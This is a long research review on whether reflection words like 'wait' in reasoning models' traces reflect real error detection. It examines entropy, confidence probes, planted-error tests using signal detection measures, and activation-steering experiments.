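Comparing several solutions to the same problem controls for difficulty. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) did this with just over a million traces. They trained instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using the same kind of reinforcement learning as DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Every 50 training steps, they sampled eight solutions per problem at each of four temperatures. All the models attempted mathematics problems (MATH-500), and the smallest was also trained on cryptic crossword clues and on Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding vehicles out of the way to free a car.

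A trace counted as containing a "shift" only if it had a cue such as "wait" and the model then materially changed its plan. GPT-4o judged the second condition and agreed well with human annotators (κ = 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Only 6.31% of traces contained a shift, and shifts didn't become more frequent with training. The table gives the results for the smallest model.

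| | Crosswords | MATH-500 | Rush Hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces with a shift | 1.2% | 2.6% | 14.3% |
| Accuracy without a shift | 9.6% | 32.7% | about 0% |
| Accuracy with a shift | 20.1% | 14.4% | about 0% |
| Difference on the same problem, in points | +3.3 | −8.3 | −0.03 |
| Odds of a shift when uncertainty is higher | × 2.05 | × 0.58 | × 1.19 |

Across all three tasks, accuracy was 2.6% with a shift and 16.4% without one. This comparison is misleading because about 83% of the shifts came from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved. On MATH-500, the gap shrinks from 18 points to about 8 when we compare solutions to the same problem, so more than half of the original gap came from differences between problems. For crosswords, the difference between solutions to the same clue was not statistically detectable. The raw crossword figures are inconsistent, since shifted solutions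 are 10.5 points more accurate in one of the paper's tables and 6.2 points less accurate in another.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro conclude that shifts are symptoms of unstable reasoning, not a mechanism for self-correction. But lower accuracy after a shift is also what we might expect if errors trigger shifts. The invented model A, which reflects because of an error signal, writes "wait" after 600 of 1,000 wrong answers and 200 of 1,000 right ones. If it repairs half of those 600 wrong answers and spoils none of the right ones, 500 of its 800 reflecting responses end up right, or 62.5%. Among the 1,200 responses without a reflection, 800 are right, or 67%. Reflecting responses are less accurate even though the error signal works and every change helps. Final accuracy therefore can't show what triggered a shift.

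The detector also misses some reflections, because a recheck that leaves the plan unchanged doesn't count as a shift and because the judge was given at most 4,096 characters of each trace. That covers most or all of the reasoning in these models, whose training limited them to 750 tokens on mathematics, but only a small part of a long DeepSeek-R1 trace. The comparison with DeepSeek-R1 is therefore limited, and its results are inconsistent, with a shift rate of 4.96% in one place and no more than 0.25% in another.

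A model can also write "wait" because its prompt includes an instruction to do so. The crossword prompt included an instruction to begin the next attempt with "Wait, we need to reconsider" whenever a check failed. If the model followed this instruction, it may have detected the failed check, but the word "wait" came from the prompt.

### Uncertainty about the next token

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro measured uncertainty as the entropy of the next-token probabilities, averaged over the whole response:

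$$\bar H = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H_t, \qquad H_t = -\sum_v p_t(v)\log p_t(v).$$

Here $p_t(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at position $t$. Entropy is zero if the model is certain of the next token and increases as the probability is spread over more tokens. They then estimated

$$\log\frac{P(\text{shift})}{1-P(\text{shift})} = a_{\text{problem}} + \beta \bar H,$$

where each problem has its own baseline $a_{\text{problem}}$. The estimate of $\beta$ therefore depends on differences between attempts at the same problem.

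With all three tasks combined, raising the entropy by one standard deviation multiplied the odds of a shift by 0.77 (95% interval 0.58 to 1.02), so uncertain traces contained, if anything, fewer shifts. However, higher entropy went with fewer shifts only in mathematics, where one would most expect self-correction. On crosswords and Rush Hour, it went with more.

This is evidence against a simple rule that uncertain models reflect more, but I don't put much weight on the individual effects because the analysis doesn't control for temperature.

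Higher temperatures usually raise entropy. On MATH-500, shifts appeared in 2.2% of traces at the highest temperature and in an average of 2.8% at the three lower ones. On crosswords, the figures were 2.4% and 0.8%. Temperature alone could therefore explain why the association between entropy and shifts is negative in mathematics and positive on crosswords.

Average entropy is also a poor measure of the model's state just before "wait". The average includes the text generated after "wait", and entropy rises when the next sentence could be phrased in many ways, even if the model's confidence in the answer is high.

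Shifts did not reliably help uncertain models either. Among the 20% of mathematics traces with the highest entropy, those with a shift were 7.4 points less accurate than those without. Among the remaining 80%, the gap was 22.9 points. The gap may be smaller for the most uncertain traces only because they were usually wrong with or without a shift.

Prompting the model to reconsider worked better. After each first attempt, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro queried the model again, adding a sentence that began "Wait, we need to reconsider". Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, and the gain was larger for high-entropy traces. They added the sentence whether the first answer was right or wrong, so reconsidering can help even when no detected error triggers it.

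### Confidence just before the model continues or stops

*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) measured how confident three 32-billion-parameter models were in individual answers within their traces, using five sets of mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions. After each sentence in which a model proposed an answer, the researchers added the words "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is". They measured confidence as the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. The traces already existed, so the added words couldn't affect whether the model continued.

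Cheng and colleagues compared this confidence with whether the proposal was the last one in the trace. Within traces, the rank correlation was 0.22, out of a maximum they give as 0.57. The maximum is below 1 because the outcome is yes-or-no. If a share $p$ of the proposals are final, the maximum is about $\sqrt{3p(1-p)}$, which is 0.59 when 13% are final.

Dividing a correlation by its maximum possible value, halving the result and adding 0.5 gives an approximate AUROC. Here, the AUROC is the chance that a final proposal's confidence, relative to the average for its trace, is higher than an earlier proposal's.

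| Model | All traces | Right final answer | Wrong final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.57 |

Confidence therefore predicts stopping moderately well, and differences between problems can't explain this. But this is only weak evidence about whether the models detect errors. In 84% to 89% of traces, the model proposed only one distinct answer and repeated it several times, so changes in confidence between repetitions can't reflect changes in correctness. In two of the models, the association was also clearly weaker when the final answer was wrong, which is where an error signal would matter most.

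Position in the trace is another possible explanation. The model stops after its last proposal, so anything that rises steadily during a trace will appear to predict stopping. Confidence does seem to rise. In the samples that Cheng and colleagues used to find a confidence direction, high-confidence proposals came later in the sequence of proposals than low-confidence ones, by about 27% of the sequence's length on average. A model that stopped after a fixed number of checks, and became more confident with each one, would produce the same kind of correlation between confidence and stopping.

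The models often continued past a proposed answer without writing a marker such as "Wait", "But" or "Hmm". Such a word came directly after 52% to 62% of the earlier proposals, depending on the model, and after less than 2% of the final ones. At the end of some traces, the model writes a phrase like "Given how much time I have spent" and then gives an answer it expresses little confidence in, without checking again.

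Cheng and colleagues also measured confidence from the hidden states. They took the difference between the average hidden states for high-confidence and low-confidence replies to their question, then measured how far the state at the end of each proposal lay along that direction. Higher values correlated with a lower probability that the next word would be a marker (correlations between −0.46 and −0.68). This is fairly direct evidence that markers are more likely when internal confidence is low, and the confidence was measured before the marker.

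These correlations combine proposals from different problems, so difficulty could account for some of them. The state at the end of a proposal may also contain the next word the model plans to write. Cheng and colleagues found that the confidence direction is almost unrelated to the one that separates final proposals from earlier ones, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03. That makes it less likely that the planned word affects the confidence readings, but readings along two nearly perpendicular directions can still be correlated on real hidden states.

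The same measure predicted whether a proposal was final in Olmo 3 and Qwen3, with correlations of 0.49 and 0.64, but the correlation was zero in the distilled model. Olmo 3 and Qwen3 were trained with reinforcement learning, so Cheng and colleagues suggest testing whether this training strengthens the link between confidence and stopping. The comparison included only one distilled model, so the difference could have many other causes.

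The entropy of the sentence that stated the answer was not significantly related to whether the proposed answer was final. Entropy is closer to first-order confidence, so the contrast with the model's stated confidence hints that a second-order evaluation may matter more for stopping. However, entropy could also have failed to predict stopping because it mixes doubt about the answer with doubt about wording.

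No published study seems to test whether a correctness probe's score just before a marker predicts that marker within the same problem. Researchers could start with the 11% to 16% of traces that contain more than one distinct answer. They could compare right and wrong proposals for the same problem at similar positions, and check whether the probe's score predicts "wait" after controlling for the model's stated confidence. If it did, reflection would depend on something more specific than general doubt.

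## Do models reflect more often after a planted error?

Models make most of their own mistakes on hard problems and in long solutions, so what they write after a mistake may be due to the difficulty or the length. Researchers can avoid this by planting the mistake themselves. They copy a correct partial solution, change one arithmetic step in the copy, and have the model continue both versions as if it had written them. The problem, the length and nearly all of the wording are the same in both versions, so they can't explain a difference in what the model writes next.

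Kou and colleagues ran this test on OLMo-3 at several points in its training. They used a word-matching rule to record whether a reflection marker appeared within the next two sentences, so nobody had to judge whether a passage was a real reflection.

### Hits and false alarms

The hit rate $H$ is the share of faulty versions after which the marker appears, and the false-alarm rate $F$ is the same share for correct versions. In the OLMo-3 base model, which had already learned "wait" during mid-training, the word followed 47.1% of the faulty versions and 19.9% of the correct ones. At the last zero-RL checkpoint, the rates were 73.7% and 25.4%.

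A model can raise its hit rate just by writing "wait" more often everywhere. Signal detection theory therefore separates how well a response distinguishes two conditions from how readily it occurs. In its simplest form, each step produces some amount of evidence $x$ that the step is wrong, and the model writes "wait" when $x$ exceeds a threshold $t$. For correct steps, $x$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For wrong steps, the mean is $d'$ and the spread is the same. This gives

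$$F = 1 - \Phi(t), \qquad H = 1 - \Phi(t - d'),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $z$ as the inverse of $\Phi$, it follows that

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right].$$

If $d'$ is 0, "wait" is equally common after both versions. The criterion $c$ equals $t - d'/2$, which is how far the threshold lies above the midpoint between the two means. A positive $c$ means the model misses errors more often than it raises false alarms, and a negative $c$ means the reverse.

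For the base model, $z(0.471) = -0.073$ and $z(0.199) = -0.845$, so

$$d' = -0.073 + 0.845 = 0.77, \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}(-0.073 - 0.845) = 0.46.$$

For the last checkpoint, $d'$ is 1.29 (95% interval 1.16 to 1.44) and the criterion is 0.01. If the normal model holds, the two values of $d'$ correspond to AUROCs of about 0.71 and, for the last checkpoint, 0.82. After zero-RL, "wait" therefore distinguishes planted errors about as well as many correctness probes distinguish natural ones, although planted errors may be easier to spot.

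Kou and colleagues had expected "wait" to lose its connection to errors, because reinforcement learning rewards even a needless "wait" in a successful solution. They registered a prediction that false alarms would rise and $d'$ would not, but $d'$ rose by more than enough to reject it. They describe "wait" after training as a more sensitive but more liberal alarm.

"More liberal" is a little misleading, because more than half of the 0.45 fall in the criterion needs no change in the model's readiness to write "wait" after a correct step. If wrong steps produced stronger evidence and the threshold stayed fixed, the midpoint would move up and the criterion would fall by half the rise in $d'$, which is 0.26. The threshold itself also fell, from 0.85 to 0.66, which corresponds to the modest rise in false alarms.

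The registered outcome counted any of a list of markers, including "wait", "hmm", "actually", "but" and "however". The table shows the results for this outcome in three training runs. The last two columns can be calculated from $d'$ and the criterion.

| Model | $d'$ | Criterion | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B, base | 0.57 | 0.11 | 57% | 35% |
| OLMo-3 7B, after zero-RL | 1.09 | −0.24 | 78% | 38% |
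| OLMo-3 7B Think, before RL | 0.82 | −0.14 | 71% | 39% |
| OLMo-3 7B Think, after RL | 1.02 | −0.19 | 76% | 37% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B Think, before RL | 0.97 | −0.20 | 75% | 39% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B Think, after RL | 0.86 | −0.05 | 68% | 35% |

After supervised fine-tuning, the Think models' markers already distinguished errors better than the base model's did, and reinforcement learning had little further effect. The large improvement under zero-RL comes from a single training run, so another run might not repeat it.

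### What a "wait" tells a reader

A reader who sees "wait" wants to know the chance that an error came before it, which also depends on how common errors are. Suppose one step in ten is wrong. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{error} \mid \text{wait}) = \frac{0.1\,H}{0.1\,H + 0.9\,F}.$$

For the base model, this is $0.0471 / (0.0471 + 0.1791)$, or about 21%. After zero-RL, it is $0.0737 / (0.0737 + 0.2286)$, or about 24%, so about three in four reflections would still follow a correct step. The hit rate rose by more than 26 points, but a "wait" became only slightly better evidence of an error, because nine steps in ten are correct and false alarms also became more common.

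The absence of "wait" changed more as evidence. Under the same assumption, the chance that a step with no "wait" after it is wrong falls from 6.8% to 3.8%. If half the steps were wrong, about 70% of "waits" would follow an error in the base model and 74% after zero-RL. A "wait" can therefore be weak evidence of an error on easy problems, where few steps are wrong, and fairly strong evidence on hard ones.

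The test also suggests that most of the increase in "wait" during zero-RL has little to do with new errors. If one step in ten were wrong, the share of steps followed by "wait" would rise from 22.6% to 30.2%, an increase of a third, but in ordinary solutions the word became about two and a half times as frequent per thousand tokens. Repeated "wait"s within one reflection presumably explain part of the gap, since the test counts them only once. On one MATH problem that both models solved, the base model wrote the word 10 times and the last checkpoint wrote it 36 times. The last checkpoint's uses include "Wait, 2 is 2/1.", which restates a correct value.

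### When another model labels the reflections

Counting words doesn't show whether a model revised anything, so many researchers have another language model label the revisions. Kou and colleagues checked this practice with a blind audit of 60 sentences from the OLMo-3 base model and a late zero-RL checkpoint. A panel of ten people with PhD-level training agreed on a label for each sentence, and two judge models labelled the same sentences. Kou and colleagues weighted the sentences to estimate how often each checkpoint revises.

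| Labels from | Base model | After zero-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Human panel | 1.3% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.0% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.5% | 12.9% |

Revisions became much more common during zero-RL according to the human labels, but half as common according to the labels from Qwen2.5-7B, the main judge. The rate estimated from human labels for the later checkpoint is uncertain (95% interval 4.4% to 36.0%), though even the low end is above the base model's 1.3%.

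The usual check, agreement with human labels, would hardly have revealed the problem, because κ was only slightly lower for Qwen2.5-7B (0.64) than for gpt-oss-20b (0.71). Where the disagreements occurred matters more. If only 1.3% of the base model's sentences were revisions, Qwen2.5-7B's rate of 26.0% means that it wrongly flagged about a quarter of the ordinary sentences. At the later checkpoint, it flagged slightly fewer sentences than the panel did.

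This matters for studies that compare groups of responses. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro used a judge and found no increase in strategy changes during training, but a judge that overcounted early in training could hide a real increase. In the study by Boppana and colleagues, a judge that mistook hesitant wording for real doubt could exaggerate the difference between confident and less confident responses. The audit suggests that researchers should check a judge's agreement with people separately in each group they compare. It doesn't show that the labels in these two studies are wrong, because both used stronger judges than Qwen2.5-7B.

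### The same error in a user's message

Planted errors can also test whether a model's response to a mistake depends on who appears to have made it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) places identical errors in the model's own unfinished response and in the user's message. For example, if the model's response to "What is the answer of 1 + 1?" already contains "The answer is 3", the model may stop there. If the user writes the same sentence, the model points out that the answer is 2.

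Tsui measured the gap with

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the model's text})}{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the user's message})},$$

where "correct" means that the model ends with the right answer. Across 14 open models not trained for long reasoning, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on trivial questions, on grade-school word problems with errors written by GPT-4.1, and on harder mathematics with real errors from language models.

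| Condition | Trivial questions | Word problems | Harder mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the model's text | 49.9 | 18.3 | 20.0 |
| The same, followed by "However" | 89.7 | 60.2 | 43.8 |
| The same, followed by "But" | 92.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| The same, followed by "Wait" | 95.7 | 79.6 | 50.4 |
| Error in the user's message | 91.0 | 88.1 | 62.0 |

Adding "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, so the models could have reached the right answer in many cases where they left the error alone. Their failure to reflect didn't show that they couldn't find the error.

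Placing the error in a user's message or in the model's own answer changes more than the apparent author. After a user's message, the model starts a new response and can solve the problem from the beginning, perhaps without noticing the error. After its own finished answer, the model may be most likely to stop. Adding "Wait" or "But" prevents this. All three added words also suggest that a correction is coming, so a neutral opener such as "Next," would be a useful control.

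Errors in the user's message also produced 179.5% more correction markers on the word problems and 73.6% more on the harder mathematics. This is direct evidence that the same mistake can produce different amounts of reflection in different contexts. Even if a model has an error signal, something else must also affect whether the signal leads to "wait".

Training seems to affect how well models recover from errors in their own text. Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 reasoning traces that contained corrections, almost none of them about mathematics. The model's accuracy on the word problems after errors in its own text rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. Reasoning models had small blind spots, and some did better when the error was in their own text.

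After a planted error in a word problem, QwQ-32B's first word was "Wait" 72.5% of the time. This is close to OLMo-3's hit rate after zero-RL, but it is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate. If QwQ-32B also wrote "Wait" after 70% of correct solutions, the word would be nearly useless as a sign of error. Tsui's benchmark measures whether models recover from errors and contains no matching correct solutions, so it can't supply that rate.

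Kou and colleagues inserted "Wait," after correct steps, using "Next," as the neutral control. As judged by Qwen2.5-7B, the OLMo-3 base model revised the correct step in 11.7% of continuations after "Wait," and 5.0% after "Next,". At the last zero-RL checkpoint, the figures were 20.8% and 5.5%. "Wait" may therefore lead a model to revise its work even when nothing is wrong. But in a separate audit of such continuations, Qwen2.5-7B detected only 26.8% of the revisions that people identified, so the sizes of these differences are unreliable.

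### Steering away from the model's own turn

Tsui then looked for an internal difference behind the blind spot. At the last token of each error, the hidden states $h$ differ depending on whether the error is in the model's response or the user's message. Averaging over $N$ errors gives a direction,

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left(h_i^{\text{model}} - h_i^{\text{user}}\right),$$

which Tsui calls the conversational-role direction. Subtracting it moves the state towards the one the model would have if the user had written the error. Tsui did this at layer 13 of two models while they processed errors in their own text.

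In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on the word problems rose from 1.9% to 25.8% at a steering strength of 3 and 31.4% at a strength of 5. A random direction of the same size left it at 2.8% or below, and the opposite direction reduced it almost to zero. With the error in the user's message, accuracy was 65.2%, so steering closed nearly half the gap. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 19.0% to 60.8% at a strength of 5, compared with 19.2% for the random direction.

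The direction came from the word problems but also helped on the harder mathematics, where steering at a strength of 3 raised Llama's accuracy from 2.0% to 13.4%. On the trivial questions, however, random steering at the same strength reduced Llama's accuracy from 13.6% to zero, so some of the difference between real and random steering there was due to the harm done by random steering.

These results show that a representation of whose turn it is can affect whether a model corrects an error, but not that the direction represents the error. At a steering strength of 5, Llama sometimes wrote the marker that opens a new assistant turn before it gave a correction, which suggests that steering partly works by making the model start again.

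Adding "Wait" seems to work differently from steering. Tsui measured how far the word moves the hidden state along the steering direction. The shift was equivalent to steering at an average strength of 0.09 in Llama and 0.01 in Qwen, far below the strengths that produced large improvements. At layer 13, the two methods therefore change nearly independent parts of the state, though their effects could still converge in later layers.

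### Errors that disappear without comment

A model can also avoid a planted error without mentioning it. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, changed one step in a correct solution, cut off everything after it and let the model continue. They sorted the continuations into three kinds. In silent bypass, the model reaches the right answer without commenting on the error. In self-correction, it points out the inconsistency and recovers. In error propagation, it ends with a wrong answer.

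Of 21,238 continuations from Gemma-2-9B, an instruction-tuned model, 45.3% were silent bypasses, 26.9% were self-corrections and 27.8% propagated the error. The table compares this model with a distilled 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on grade-school word problems (GSM8K), knowledge questions (MMLU) and difficult reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard).

| Model | Problems | Silent bypass | Self-correction | Error propagation |
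|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | GSM8K | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | MMLU | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | BIG-Bench Hard | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |
| Distilled DeepSeek-R1 | GSM8K | 83.9% | 10.9% | 5.1% |
| Distilled DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU | 51.3% | 46.0% | 2.7% |
| Distilled DeepSeek-R1 | BIG-Bench Hard | 41.0% | 42.3% | 16.8% |

On the word problems, Gemma recovered from about 96% of the errors but commented on only 1.6% of them. A low marker rate therefore doesn't show that a model didn't detect the errors. The model might represent the written number as wrong and continue with the right one. Or it might ignore the written number and work from the question, without comparing the two.

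The rates of explicit correction are uncertain because how a judge separates silent bypass from self-correction depends heavily on its instructions. Jia and Mu had a judge model relabel the continuations that reached the right answer, using four different prompts. The share labeled silent bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. Two human annotators agreed on 97.4% of 500 continuations, but their agreed labels matched the published ones on only 76.0%. Most of the mismatches were continuations published as self-corrections that both annotators labeled silent bypass, so the true rates of self-correction are probably lower than the table suggests.

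The kind of planted text could also affect these rates. In the word problems, Jia and Mu changed numbers or operations. In the other sets, they inserted sentences that asserted a wrong answer with great confidence or ruled out the right one. The models may have commented on these sentences partly because they stood out from the surrounding text.

### What planted errors prove

If the hit rate and the false-alarm rate differ, reflection depends on something that differs between the two texts. In OLMo-3 after zero-RL, the hit rate was nearly three times the false-alarm rate, so about two thirds of the "wait"s after planted errors seem to depend on the change. This is good evidence that "wait" doesn't depend only on position or rhythm.

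More frequent reflection after a planted error is weaker evidence of an error signal, because changing a correct number to a wrong one can also create a visible inconsistency. Suppose the original text is "17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, so the total is 408." Changing 408 to 398 leaves correct parts that no longer add up to the total. A model that made its own error might instead write "17 × 4 = 58, so the total is 398." Here the addition is right, and only checking the multiplication would reveal the error. A model could detect many planted errors by comparing written numbers, as Bertolazzi and colleagues' digit-matching heads do, and still miss its own.

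The wrong number is also unexpected. A model normally assigns a reasonable probability to a number it writes itself, but it may assign almost none to a planted one. "Wait" could then appear because the token was improbable, rather than because the model detected an error. That would still be a response to the model's own computation, but a correct number in an unusual form, such as 816/2 for 408, might trigger it too.

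Results on natural mistakes suggest that planted ones are easier to correct. When Tsui showed models their own uncorrected errors in a user's message, they corrected only 4.3% to 10.8%, compared with an average of 88.1% for planted errors in word problems. The comparison favors planted errors, since the natural ones came from different, often harder problems and from solutions in which the model had already failed to correct itself. Still, a high rate of "wait" after planted errors may be a poor guide to how often it follows the mistakes a model actually makes.

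### Adding a probe to the test

To help show what the model responds to, a researcher could train a probe on natural right and wrong answers, then apply it to both planted versions just after the changed step and before any marker. If the probe's score differed between the versions but the marker rate did not, the model would represent the error without using it for reflection. A difference in the marker rate alone would mean the model was responding to something the probe can't detect.

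When both change, the researcher can test whether the score accounts for the effect of the error:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{marker})}{1-P(\text{marker})} = a_{\text{pair}} + \beta E + \gamma s.$$

Here $E$ is 1 for the faulty version and 0 for the correct one, $s$ is the probe's score, and $a_{\text{pair}}$ is each pair's own baseline. If adding $s$ reduces $\beta$ from a large value to nearly zero, the information in the score could explain why the error makes reflection more likely. If adding $s$ hardly changes $\beta$, reflection depends mainly on some other difference between the texts.

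This comparison would still be misleading if the probe detected mismatched numbers. The researcher would need texts in which errors and mismatches vary separately, as in this example.

| Text | Contains an error | Numbers match |
|---|---|---|
| "17 × 24 = 408. The hall has 408 seats." | No | Yes |
| "17 × 24 = 408. The hall has 398 seats." | Yes | No |
| "17 × 24 = 398. The hall has 398 seats." | Yes | Yes |
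| "17 × 24 = 408. After losing 10, the hall has 398 seats." | No | No |

If a mismatch triggers "wait", the word should be common after the second and fourth texts; if an error signal triggers it, after the second and third. The probe's scores should follow the same pattern as the markers, because otherwise the probe and the model are responding to different things. The probe would also need the earlier controls for a planned "wait".

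Jia and Mu combined planted errors with probes, but their probes predicted what the model would do, not whether the text was wrong. The probes used hidden states from before, at and after the changed step. The best probe for silent bypass was 79.4% accurate in Gemma, 12.2 percentage points better than always guessing the more common outcome. A probe could make such predictions from the problem's difficulty, without detecting the error.

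Their experience also shows how wording can corrupt the labels. They first sorted the continuations with a rule that looked for words such as "wait" and "actually", but the rule counted correction words in the planted text as the model's own. A probe reproduced the resulting three categories with 99.9% accuracy. With labels from a judge model, the same kind of probe on the same hidden states reached only 75.0%.

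Jia and Mu's accurate predictions also gave them little control over Gemma's behaviour. Adding a probe's direction for error propagation at layer 21 changed none of 726 silent bypasses. A combination of eight directions changed only 14 of 57 cases in which the model had followed the error, even at its strongest setting.

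## Does changing the internal state change whether the model reflects?

Steering experiments on reflection can aim at either of two links in the chain that leads to "wait":

$$\text{error signal} \;\to\; \text{marker state} \;\to\; \text{"wait"}$$

The marker state is whatever in the hidden states directly makes "wait" probable. Every "wait" has one, even an imitated one. If a researcher changes the marker state and sees more or fewer reflections, the result shows that this state controls reflection. To learn whether errors activate the state, the researcher has to change the error signal instead and check whether the frequency of markers changes.

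### Features that promote or suppress "wait"

Troitskii and colleagues looked for the marker state in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They used a crosscoder, a small network that describes the hidden states of two models with one shared list of features. Here the two models were the distilled model and its base model. From their hidden states after layer 15, $h^{R}$ and $h^{B}$, the crosscoder computes

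$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_R h^{R} + W_B h^{B} + b)$$

and then reconstructs both states from $f$. Training penalises active features, so only a few of the 32,768 entries of $f$ should be above zero at any token. Each feature $j$ also has a direction $v_j$ in the reasoning model's hidden states, which researchers can use for steering. Nobody tells the crosscoder what the features should represent.

Troitskii and colleagues then estimated how much each feature contributes to "wait". If $M$ is the total probability of the word in its various spellings, the contribution of feature $j$ is the drop in $M$ when the feature is set to zero. If the probability falls from 0.30 to 0.22, for instance, the contribution is 0.08. Testing every feature separately would take 32,768 extra runs per text, so they used a linear approximation based on the gradient of $M$:

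$$m_j \approx f_j \,(v_j \cdot \nabla_h M).$$

They averaged this over 620 responses, each cut off just before the first "wait", and kept the 50 features that most promote the word and the 50 that most suppress it. Many features in both groups also occur in the base model.

The promoting features mostly respond to "wait" and "But" in the text. The suppressing features are more varied. One responds to the final answer in a mathematical solution, so a representation that the work is finished may be part of what suppresses "wait".

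Troitskii and colleagues tested the features causally on one response, to a question about three prime numbers that add up to 100. They continued it from just before its first "wait", steering with each of the 100 features at ten strengths, which gave 1,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens. Adding a suppressing feature delayed the next "wait" considerably, and subtracting it made the word come sooner. Adding a promoting feature should also have made it come sooner, but on average it caused a slight delay, which the researchers attribute to steering too strongly.

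Adding many of the promoting features produced strings like "WaitWait", and subtracting them made the word disappear. Troitskii and colleagues' best guess is that these features do little more than produce the word. Other features changed what the model did next. Adding one of them made the model finish its answer, while subtracting it made the model write "Wait a second, hold on" and look for another possibility. Steering with others made the model start over, bring up unrelated facts or repeat "I don't know" in sentences that no longer made sense.

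They also steered the model on 100 MATH problems, using one of four features at a time and only for the first 100 tokens. The three suppressing features left accuracy at 79% to 84%, compared with 81% without steering, and made the median response 21% to 39% longer. The promoting feature made responses 45% longer and reduced accuracy to 61%. Features that make "wait" less likely as the next word can therefore still lead to more reasoning, perhaps because some of them make the model start over.

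A single trace is limited evidence for claims about individual features, but the way the features were chosen is a bigger limitation for determining what triggers reflection. Every text in the attribution step ended just before "wait", and correctness was not a factor. The step could therefore have selected features that respond to finished calculations as well as features that respond to mistakes.

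### Directions for backtracking and uncertainty

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, started from labelled behaviours instead of a particular word. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to help write 500 tasks in ten categories, and collected responses from distilled DeepSeek-R1 models with 1.5, 8 and 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o labelled the passages in which a model abandoned its approach for another (backtracking) or stated its confidence (uncertainty estimation).

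For each behaviour and layer, they computed a difference of means,

$$u = \text{mean}(h \mid \text{labelled passages}) - \text{mean}(h \mid \text{all text}),$$

and scaled it to the length of an average hidden state. To pick a layer, they estimated how strongly adding $u$ just before a labelled passage would change the model's next-token probabilities. The best layers for backtracking were 12, 17 and 29 in the 8-, 1.5- and 14-billion-parameter models.

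On 50 new tasks, adding the backtracking vector increased the share of tokens in backtracking passages, and subtracting it reduced that share. The uncertainty vector had the same kind of effect on statements of uncertainty. Venhoff and colleagues show the size of these changes only in a chart. The direction of the effect was consistent across models, so the vectors probably control these behaviours.

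The vectors are less informative about the moment before a reflection. Venhoff and colleagues averaged over the token before each labelled passage and up to about ten tokens within it, so most of the average can come from text like "Wait, let me try another approach". Adding such a vector puts the model in a state resembling the middle of a reflection, and it may continue in that style regardless of what normally starts a reflection.

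Two related studies also find directions by contrasting more reflection with less. *Unveiling the Latent Directions of Reflection in Large Language Models* (2025) gives models a faulty solution to a word problem and compares three levels of reflection, the highest of which follows an added instruction such as "wait". The resulting direction can increase or inhibit reflection, but the study doesn't compare faulty reasoning with correct reasoning.

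*ReflCtrl* (2025) reports that hidden states lie further along its reflection direction when the model is more uncertain, and that suppressing this direction reduces the cost of generating responses by up to 43.2% without loss of accuracy. The correlation with uncertainty suggests that uncertainty may help trigger reflection. But a model can be uncertain without having detected an error, and the correlation alone doesn't show that uncertainty comes before reflection.

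The invented models A and B from earlier show why these methods can't reveal the trigger. Model A writes "wait" in response to an error signal, and model B in response to fractions. In each model, the trigger is present after 1,000 of 2,000 answers and leads to "wait" 800 times. So the trigger is present in all 800 cases with a "wait" and in 200 of the 1,200 cases without one, or 17%. Subtracting the average state without "wait" from the average state with it gives a vector that contains $1 - 0.17 = 0.83$ of the trigger's direction. That direction represents error in model A and fractions in model B, but adding the vector increases the frequency of "wait" by the same amount in both.

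### An error signal behind a requested verdict

Kumaran and colleagues tested an internal signal from earlier in the process. They gave Gemma 3 27B, an instruction-tuned model, 7,227 factual questions from the TriviaQA dataset. The model answered each question and stated its confidence. In a new prompt, it saw the question and its answer, judged whether the answer was correct, and then gave a second answer. The model always chose its most probable token, so none of its errors came from random sampling.

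The model answered 75.5% of the questions correctly the first time and 79.2% the second. It accepted 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. Its verdicts distinguished wrong answers from right ones fairly well, with a $d'$ of 1.67. The criterion for rejecting an answer was 1.34, so the model rarely rejected one. OLMo-3 after zero-RL had a lower $d'$ for "wait" after planted errors, 1.29, but a criterion near zero. The tasks are too different to rank the two models, but the results show that a model can be good at telling its wrong answers from its right ones and still accept most of the wrong ones.

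Gemma rejected errors more easily when it hadn't made them itself. $d'$ was 2.57 when Kumaran and colleagues replaced the model's answer with a plausible wrong answer it hadn't given, and 5.08 when they replaced it with an unrelated one. This supports the suspicion that tests with planted errors overstate how well models notice their own errors.

Kumaran and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict the verdict from the hidden state at the newline right after the answer. A token's hidden state can depend only on earlier text, so this state can reflect the question and the answer but not the later request for a verdict.

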